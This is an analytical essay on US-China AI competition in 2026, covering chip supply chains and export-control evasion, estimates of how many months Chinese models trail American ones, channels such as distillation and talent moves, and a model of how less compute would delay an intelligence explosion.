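No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, using ASML's machines. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. The leading makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Companies such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States then package and test the chips.

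Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, as do about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply.

A country can lead AI research without controlling the chip supply chain, as the United States does. It needs enough money to outbid other buyers, and the countries along the chain must allow the sale. If the supply stops, the chips already in its data centres will keep working for years.

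That protection wears off quickly, because the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country that could not buy new chips for a year would keep its existing machines, but its share of the world's compute would fall by about 70 per cent if the world's stock kept growing at that rate.

### How export controls work, and how buyers evade them

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers chips from foreign factories that rely on American technology, so it applies to TSMC. Related rules restrict sales of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls on the machines.

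American policy has changed several times. In 2026 Nvidia could get licences to sell China the H200, essentially an H100 with more memory, if it showed that the sales would not reduce the supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. But about 600,000 H200s then sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026).

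Chinese companies have also got round the controls in several ways, and smuggling is the best documented. Epoch AI made two estimates of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, one from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from the resale market. Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the estimates should roughly agree, and they overlapped substantially. The combined range was 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025.

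Customs records are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report an even larger mismatch for Taiwan. Some of the Taiwan mismatch is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI hardware.

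Huawei also obtained about 3 million chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become chips, by ordering from TSMC through another company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that they were equal in computing power to about a million H100s. If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's compute, the total is about 2 million, so smuggling and this order could together account for most of it. China's current share is therefore weak evidence of the share it would have if export controls worked.

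Renting chips was simpler, and often legal. Chinese companies used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Nanos and colleagues point out that they could even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) describes the rule as part of a simultaneous move against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). It is too early to know how well this will work. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group considers a course between strict enforcement and bargaining with China most likely.

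### What the controls have cost China

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that the controls had made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. If they also spent a quarter as much on chips, they would have got about 1/(4 × 1.6) of the compute, or a little under a sixth, which is close to the seven-to-one ratio Epoch AI found. On these figures, lower spending explains more of the gap than higher prices do, although some companies may have spent less because they could not find chips to buy.

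Chinese chips have other drawbacks. In 2025, Epoch AI described their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to 1 per cent by 2028. Chinese factories will be making more high-bandwidth memory by then, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, or about 100 times as much compute in total.

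American policy can change China's chip supply much faster than Huawei can. IFP, a think tank that favours strict controls, forecast that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and no chips were smuggled in. If it approved exports of the B30A, an Nvidia chip proposed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four. CFR, another think tank, calculated that three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

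### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei customers it would never otherwise have had. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's slower hardware and bad software, but one that can't will help Huawei find and fix the faults. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. The shortage of chips has also encouraged more efficient model designs. In testimony to Congress, Chan described new architectures from DeepSeek and Moonshot that greatly reduce the computing and memory a model needs.

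This argument is convincing about demand, and Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s suggests that Chinese officials believe it. The controls on chips encourage companies to buy from Huawei, but extra orders don't remove the limits on how much Huawei can make, which come from the controls on memory and on machines, including EUV machines. So far those limits have mattered more than the added demand.

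The balance could change if an intelligence explosion is still a long way off. The AI Futures Project thought China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it became strict. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if the explosion didn't happen until the 2030s, when its electricity would also matter more. If AI that outperforms good professionals arrives around 2050, the expert panel's median estimate, today's chip shares are a poor guide to who will lead then.

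### Why a fifth of the compute might be nearly enough

*Why America Wins* answered readers who thought the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, had underestimated China. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Although the United States had five times China's compute, the scenario had China only three to six months behind through 2028.

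The reason is that no single project uses a whole country's compute. Google, probably the largest American owner, had about 15 per cent of the world's total, OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. What a project can use is

project's share of world compute = country's share × fraction of it in that project

In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and gathers two-thirds of them into one national effort. China has 15% of the world's compute, so this effort has 10%. The leading American company has only 15 to 20%, because American chips remain scattered among rival companies. The United States has five times as much compute as China, but its leading company has 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's national effort.

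The forecast for the American share has held up well, at 72 per cent, but the forecast for China's looks too high. Epoch AI puts China's share at 10 per cent, though its measure differs slightly because it covers all the compute added since 2022. If that figure is right, two-thirds of China's compute would be less than 7 per cent of the world's. An American leader with 15 to 20 per cent would have two to three times as much, and China could not match it even by pooling all its chips. The essay was also right that Huawei would remain far behind. Its assumption of weak enforcement held until November 2026 but may no longer hold, and stronger enforcement would widen the American lead.

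American compute has become more concentrated, as the essay predicted. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Ownership is only a rough guide to a project's size, because the owners rent out much of their compute. Anthropic, for instance, uses SpaceX's Colossus 1.

China has pooled its computing power much more slowly than in the scenario. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 60 data-centre operators there, and the largest cloud company leases only about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. If that company has a similar share of China's AI chips, it has about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute. Pooling would be politically difficult. It would also be technically awkward, because China uses both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and software written for one kind needs reworking for the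 other.

An American leader could therefore have seven to ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese project. By the essay's reasoning, China's lag should be well above the three-to-six-month range, but Wang puts it at only six to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as the upper end even after the latest restrictions. Chinese developers have stayed close without the national project that was supposed to make it possible, so they must have made up for the missing chips in some other way.

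## How far behind the United States is China, and why is the gap not larger?

Estimates of China's lag published in 2026 range from a few weeks to almost a year. Both countries released new models so often that some estimates soon went out of date. But researchers also gave very different estimates for the same Chinese model in the same month, because they used different tests and meant different things by "the gap".

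### Points and months

The simplest measure is the difference between the scores of the two countries' best models on a given date, in points or per cent. The alternative is the lag, which is the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's current score.

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, shows how the gap in scores differs from the lag in time. Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best American model on the index at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, so China was 6.1 points behind. The first American model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag was five months. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the gap to 7.8 points, but the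 lag hardly changed.

The two measures also disagree because most tests have a ceiling. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On one set of competition mathematics problems they scored 100 and 97 per cent. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite programs in a different programming language, they scored 78 and 44 per cent. CAISI therefore estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the formula

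chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. It should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. But on a set of tasks where V4 Pro already solves 97 per cent, GPT-5.5 can gain less than 3 percentage points, however much better it is.

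### The percentage gaps

The smallest published gaps are percentages. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The previous year's edition used ratings from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the new figure also uses Arena ratings, it is hard to interpret because those ratings, like chess ratings, have no meaningful zero. On a rating of 1,500, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the stronger model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a useful comparison for everyday questions, many of which both models can answer well, but it is weak evidence of how they compare on difficult research.

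Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the US lead over China in AI at 15 per cent early in 2026 and 9 per cent in May. The lead was down to 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and 3 per cent by early October. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), explains that the October figure compares the scores of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (81.1) and the best Anthropic model (83.4) on the benchmark LiveBench. One new model from either country could halve or double this 2.3-point gap, and Bloomberg's analyst warned that such rankings change.

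### The lags in months

The longest consistent record comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months. Each model's score has a margin of error of several points, or a few months of progress, so the average is more reliable than the extremes.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested about two months. Part of the difference probably comes from tuning, since a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known public test. The test questions can also leak into the training data. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and used two that were not public, including PortBench. As a government agency, it is not neutral in a contest with China, and outsiders cannot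 repeat its private tests. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and only four to six on public ones.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, set off the biggest argument about the lag. It had 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), making it by far the largest open-weight model yet, and it beat the best American models in tests of web design. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, responded with a paper titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

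In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated how far the Chinese model K3 lagged on two indexes. K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to short programming problems and to agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It was about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index, partly because it did worse on research-level mathematics than an American model seven months older.

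The same thing happened with the two leading Chinese models before K3. The first column of lags below uses the Artificial Analysis index, and its figures for the two earlier models come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* The last column uses CAISI's tests for those two models and Epoch AI's index for K3. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier.

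| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Lag on Artificial Analysis index | Lag on broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 2.2 months | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 3.4 months | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

On the broader tests, China seems to have gained about three months between April and July, although the change of method for K3 makes that uncertain. The longer trend is even harder to establish. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were closest to the frontier in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. But on the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was widest a month earlier, with DeepSeek V3. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives a likely reason for such contradictions. Each benchmark is useful only for models of a certain period, so one that separated models well in 2023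 may be useless for comparing those of 2026.

The measured gap widened quickly in the autumn. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best American models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*), because American companies had released several new models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi's lag at 93 days on 3 December. Ahmed's warning of a gap of up to nine months dates from the same fortnight.

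China's released models are therefore probably four to eight months behind those of the United States. The gap is probably closer to four months for programming and closer to eight for unfamiliar problems.

### What companies keep to themselves

All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. But the models that matter most for an intelligence explosion are the ones a company's own researchers use, and American companies have kept some of those to themselves for months. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, which cites the company's documentation. Anthropic announced the model to a limited group on 7 April and released a related model, Fable 5, to the public in June. Dating Anthropic's progress from the June release would therefore place it more than three months too late. If that delay is typical, a five-month lag between public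 releases means a lag of about eight months between internal models, unless Chinese companies hold theirs back for as long.

The forecast gap is also longer than the gap measured from past models. In July, K3 matched American models from five months earlier, but scaling01 expected Chinese companies to need nine to eleven months after April to match Mythos Preview. That forecast extends past trends, which a single good model could break. Still, if American companies have just made a large jump, the time Chinese companies took to match older models is a poor guide to how long they will take to match the newest one.

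Test scores can also hide part of the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that K3 earned its scores at maximum effort, typically producing much more text per problem than its American rivals do in similar tests. This matters to a company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers on scarce chips, because it needs each chip to do as much work as possible. Thezvi put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and added that "the months are denser now". When progress is twice as fast, a four-month lag covers as much progress as eight months did before.

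### Why a seventh of the chips costs only months

China has about a seventh of the compute that the United States has, so any lag this short may seem surprising. It is roughly what the growth rates predict, however, if both countries have the same methods. Together, the yearly gains from training compute (4.5-fold) and from better methods (ninefold) come to about fortyfold. A follower with the leader's methods but only 1/k of its compute would then be behind by

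lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln 40

A sevenfold disadvantage in compute puts China 6.3 months behind the United States, and a tenfold disadvantage puts it 7.5 months behind. If methods had not improved and only compute had grown, the sevenfold disadvantage would have put China more than fifteen months behind. Rapid progress in methods makes up for missing chips, but only if a country obtains those methods.

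Each month's delay in getting new methods adds about 0.6 months to the lag. If China's methods were a year out of date, it would be more than thirteen months behind. If the true lag is eight months, China's methods can be only about three months out of date. This calculation is rough because a country's stock of chips is not the same as the compute in one training run. A lag below six months would also require some further advantage. But the calculation implies that new methods reach Chinese companies very quickly, or that those companies are finding equally good ones.

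Individual models are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

### Papers and open-weight models

Methods once spread mainly through published papers. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. The leading American companies now publish far less about their methods. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the compute it used, and its main rivals have since become similarly secretive. Yet China did not fall further behind. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that in 2022 some experts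 thought the United States was three years or more ahead. Papers from the leading American companies therefore cannot explain most of China's recent progress, though the older ones gave it a foundation.

Chinese companies now also have little to gain from American open-weight models, because their own are better. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of somebody else's training and can study its design, alter it or train it further. In 2023 several Chinese start-ups built on the design of Llama, from the American company Meta. But Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, but it scored 9 points below GPT-5, which the company launched two days later. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Kimi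 K3.1 Pro.

Chinese AI companies gain a lot from each other's published work. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek V3, and could concentrate on improving it. When a company publishes its weights and methods, the others don't have to repeat its experiments. This helps offset the scattering of China's chips, which ought to be a serious handicap. Openness has given China some of the benefits of a national project without the difficulty of pooling its machines. Chinese companies were still sharing freely in December 2026, though one that caught up with the frontier might have less reason to.

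### People and proof

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, so a few hires could bring a company methods that no paper describes. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. But such hires are probably not essential. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

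Government policies have both restricted and encouraged the flow of AI knowledge to China through people. Chinese authorities have reportedly advised leading AI researchers against travelling to the United States, which reduces informal contact. In September 2025, the American government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas, which gives Chinese graduates of American universities another reason to go home. There is no good data on how many people moved in 2026 or what they knew.

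A follower can also learn a lot from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company hid the full reasoning and did not publish the training method, but it did disclose that the ability came from reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more of it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot released comparable models on the same day. They still had to solve the technical problems, but they already knew from o1 that the approach was worth their scarce chips.

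Once a product succeeds, other researchers no longer risk spending years on something impossible, just as Soviet physicists no longer did after Hiroshima. This is also the hardest channel to close, because a company would have to conceal what its model can do as well as how it works, and it could hardly sell a model whose abilities were secret. American companies have begun to keep their strongest models internal for longer, which delays others learning what is possible. Even so, the world knew about Mythos Preview's abilities months before most people could use anything like it.

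### Distillation

Distillation needs only access to the stronger model. A company sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The company can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Most American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way, but customers can hide who they are.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, Moonshot's exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens. That is less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion tokens used in pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K2. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns general knowledge from text.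 The exchanges could matter far more in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and use tools, because a modest number of good examples can have a large effect there. That fits thezvi's judgement that K3 is "somewhat distilled" and further behind in pre-training than in post-training.

Tests of hacking ability give mixed evidence on whether distillation keeps the gap small. American companies block many requests for exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software, so a company that distills their models has less to copy, and its own model should be weakest at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3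 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. But GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation, because CAISI found it about six months behind overall and only four months behind in hacking.

Distillation became much harder in the second half of 2026, as American companies strengthened their defences and US security agencies took action. Chinese companies then went more than two months without an impressive new model, and many people concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the counterexample, since Moonshot improved its model despite the new defences. Moonshot attributes K3's quality to original work on the model's design.

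Neither the silence nor the new model settles the question. Two months is a normal interval between a company's major releases. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as K3 and mainly added much more reinforcement learning. That base is older than the strictest defences, and answers a company has already collected remain useful. The next Chinese model trained from scratch will be a better test.

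### Theft

Theft could shorten the lag more suddenly than anything else. A finished model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives, and a country that copied them could run the leader's model the same day if it had enough chips. No public evidence shows that a Chinese company has stolen the files of an American frontier model.

Other secrets have been stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. The case shows an effort to obtain American technology, but it doesn't show that China narrowed the gap, because chip designs are of limited use without factories that can make the chips. Laboratories have improved their security since the theft, but when Anthropic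 tightened its own in 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Models also become more tempting to steal as they become more valuable.

### Methods that came from China

American laboratories also use ideas developed in China. In 2015, four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and make very deep networks much easier to train. Nearly every large language model now uses them. In 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, and within about a year the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle was using it to train its models.

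Some ideas have passed back and forth between the two countries. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published Muon, a more efficient procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot then found a way to keep Muon stable in a model with a trillion parameters and published the solution, so American companies can now use it. They reveal too little for outsiders to tell how much of it they have adopted, but they have good reason to use it, so American progress may depend partly on Chinese research.

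Several Chinese experts still see original research as a weakness. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements to existing approaches. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a government research academy, also said that China lags in original innovation.

### Copying quickly and advancing alone

A follower can keep up with a leader in two ways, by doing good research itself or by copying fast, and the lag alone cannot tell them apart. A simple model makes this clear. Let the leader's pace be 1, let a be the pace that the follower could manage alone, and suppose that copying adds more when there is more to copy:

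follower's pace = a + c × lag

Here c measures how easily methods cross the border. The lag stops changing when the follower's pace is also 1, so

lag = (1 − a) / c

A follower would stay six months behind if it could manage 80 per cent of the leader's pace alone and gained another one-thirtieth of the leader's pace from copying for each month of lag. A follower that could manage only 20 per cent alone, but gained four times as much from copying for each month of lag, would also stay six months behind. The two would look the same on every benchmark.

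The two cases would look different if copying became harder. If the American measures against distillation suddenly halved c, the lag would eventually double in both cases, but after six months the stronger follower would have fallen only about half a month further behind, and the weaker one about two months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days is slight evidence for the stronger follower, but in December 2026 the measures were too recent, and the lag too uncertain, for a difference of six weeks to be visible.

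The design work behind Kimi K3 suggests that the pace at which China would advance on its own is well above zero. The exact pace is unknown, because every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese companies have always had somebody ahead of them to learn from. Their short lag is good evidence that they can copy quickly, but it isn't evidence that they would have advanced as fast alone.

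## How much longer would an intelligence explosion take with less computing power?

A country that had to advance alone would take longer if it had fewer chips. How much longer depends on how strongly research responds to extra compute, which nobody can observe for an intelligence explosion that hasn't happened. Under plausible assumptions, though, the slowdown would be less than proportional to the gap in compute, so a country with a fifth of the leader's compute would take less than five times as long.

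The most convenient model for this comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper is mainly about racing between companies, but its equations describe how compute turns into capability, and they work just as well for countries. They cover the takeoff period, from AI that automates AI programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

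### Gan's takeoff equation

Gan measures capability on a scale, F, which is 0 at the start of the takeoff period and 1 at the end. The pace at which F rises is

pace = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

Here φ(F) is research productivity, the amount of progress a given amount of compute yields when AI of capability F helps with the research. Gan assumes it rises tenfold between the start and the end. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage by which the pace rises when research compute rises by one per cent. Gan sets it at 0.5, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its pace.

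Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to the growth rate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives for training compute.

The length of the takeoff period is much less certain. Gan takes the figure of 18 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it only as an example and describes the group's forecasters as highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. As Gan notes, the group's published median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but the fastest forecast still gives a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts longer than 3.6 years, and the slowest gives the same chance that it lasts longer than 15.5 years.

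We can find the arrival date by dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F), so that one side depends only on capability and the other only on compute. Adding up the capability side from F = 0 to F = 1 gives W, the total research needed to get through the takeoff period, which is the same for everyone.

The compute side grows over time. If compute doubles every six months and ε is 0.5, research capacity (compute raised to the power ε) doubles every twelve months. Its monthly growth rate, γ, is ln 2/12, or about 5.8 per cent. A country that starts with research capacity C and finishes after T months has therefore accumulated

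W = C × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

Now take a country with k times less research compute than the leader. It starts with a capacity of C/k^ε and has the same W to get through. If the leader needs T₀ months, setting the two totals equal gives

T = (1/γ) ln[1 + k^ε (e^(γT₀) − 1)]

Gan derives this formula for companies that put different shares of their compute into research. For example, a company that halves its research share takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The national figures that follow come from applying the formula to countries, which Gan doesn't do. The algebra is the same, because having half as many chips for research slows it equally whether the other half are serving customers or the company never had them.

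### A country with a fifth of the compute

If T₀ is 18 months, e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. For a country with a fifth of the compute, k^ε is the square root of 5, or 2.24. The expression in square brackets is then 1 + 2.24 × 1.83, or 5.09, so T is 28.2 months. The table gives the result for other gaps in compute. Its last column shows the longest delay each gap could cause, however long the leader's takeoff period was.

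| Research compute compared with the leader's | Takeoff period (months) | Delay (months) | Longest possible delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half | 22.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| One fifth | 28.2 | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| One seventh | 30.5 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| One tenth | 33.1 | 15.1 | 19.9 |

A country with a tenth of the leader's compute needs less than twice as long to complete an intelligence explosion. Research speed scales with the square root of compute, so a tenth of the compute slows research to about a third of the leader's pace. The country's stock of chips also keeps doubling during this time, so it does the later and larger part of its research with far more compute than it started with.

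Growth in compute also limits the delay. Suppose compute doubles every six months in both countries, and one starts with a fifth of the leader's. It will take 13.9 months to grow fivefold and reach the amount the leader started with. From then on it could repeat the leader's path month for month and finish 13.9 months late, but the progress it had already made would let it finish sooner. The limit is the same for any value of ε. It resembles the limit in Kurzweil's model, where losing half the world's resources delayed the singularity by at most one doubling time.

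A ten-month delay may be modest, but the two countries would be very far apart in capability while it lasted. Capability accelerates so sharply in this model that the leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the capability scale and only 3 more to reach the end. When the leader finishes, the country with a fifth of the compute has covered 22 per cent of the scale.

The gap that matters is in research compute, and a country can narrow it without buying chips. Gan assumes that the leader puts half of its compute into research. If the poorer country put in 95 per cent, a fivefold gap in total compute would shrink to a 2.6-fold gap in research compute, and its takeoff period would fall from 28.2 months to 23.9. It would have to give up nearly all its income from customers, which few companies could do without government funding. The leader may also have less room to increase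 its research share than this assumes. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites the accounts of one frontier company, where at least 73 per cent of spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers.

The calculation starts both countries at the same capability on the same day, but a country with fewer chips would probably reach that capability later. If the country with a fifth of the compute started six months after the leader, it would finish only 1.4 months later than if they had started together, because its compute would have doubled while it waited and it would have missed only the six months in which it had the fewest chips.

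More seriously, the formula leaves out everything besides chips. It assumes that the poorer country's methods are as good as the leader's, and that it neither copies nor needs to. By the square-root rule, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would manage 38 per cent of the leader's pace on its own. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower six months behind the leader. That follower manages only 13 per cent on its own, and copying supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress. The formula would predict a pace that slow for a country with 58 times less compute than the leader, and the takeoff period would stretch to 47 months.

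Gan's 13 per cent is also an estimate, worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement of how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But the gap between 38 and 13 per cent shows how much could depend on a country's methods and experience, even if the estimate of its chips were exactly right.

### What if its compute also grows more slowly?

The limit on the delay disappears if the poorer country's compute grows more slowly than the leader's. Suppose it doubles once a year instead of every six months. Research capacity then doubles only every 24 months, so its growth rate, γ′, is half of γ. The formula becomes

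T = (1/γ′) ln[1 + (γ′/γ) k^ε (e^(γT₀) − 1)]

A country that starts with a fifth of the leader's compute now needs 38.5 months, 20.5 months longer than the leader. That delay is twice what it would be if both countries' compute grew at the same rate. If the leader kept doubling its chips every six months, then by the time the other country finished, the leader would have 46 times as much compute, up from five times at the start.

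A difference in growth this large is plausible for a country that cannot import chips. Somala and Bye forecast that Huawei's output could fall fourfold relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028. The same fall would occur if Huawei's output doubled every year and Nvidia's doubled every six months.

Whether growth matters more than the starting gap depends on how long the leader's takeoff lasts. The table shows the two handicaps separately for takeoffs of 9, 18 and 36 months. All figures are in months.

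| Poorer country's position | Leader takes 9 | Leader takes 18 | Leader takes 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the compute, equal growth | 16.0 | 28.2 | 48.7 |
| Equal compute, doubling only yearly | 10.2 | 22.5 | 52.1 |
| One fifth of the compute, doubling only yearly | 19.6 | 38.5 | 75.4 |

When the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months, the fivefold gap in starting compute alone adds 10.2 months to the poorer country's takeoff, while slower compute growth alone adds only 4.5. A country that starts level but grows more slowly still has most of the leader's compute for the first year, so a short takeoff ends before a large gap builds up. The two delays are equal when the leader takes about 31 months. In longer takeoffs, slower growth causes the greater delay, and that delay keeps increasing. The starting gap never adds more than 13.9 months, whereas with slower growth, each extra month in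 the leader's takeoff eventually adds almost two months to the poorer country's.

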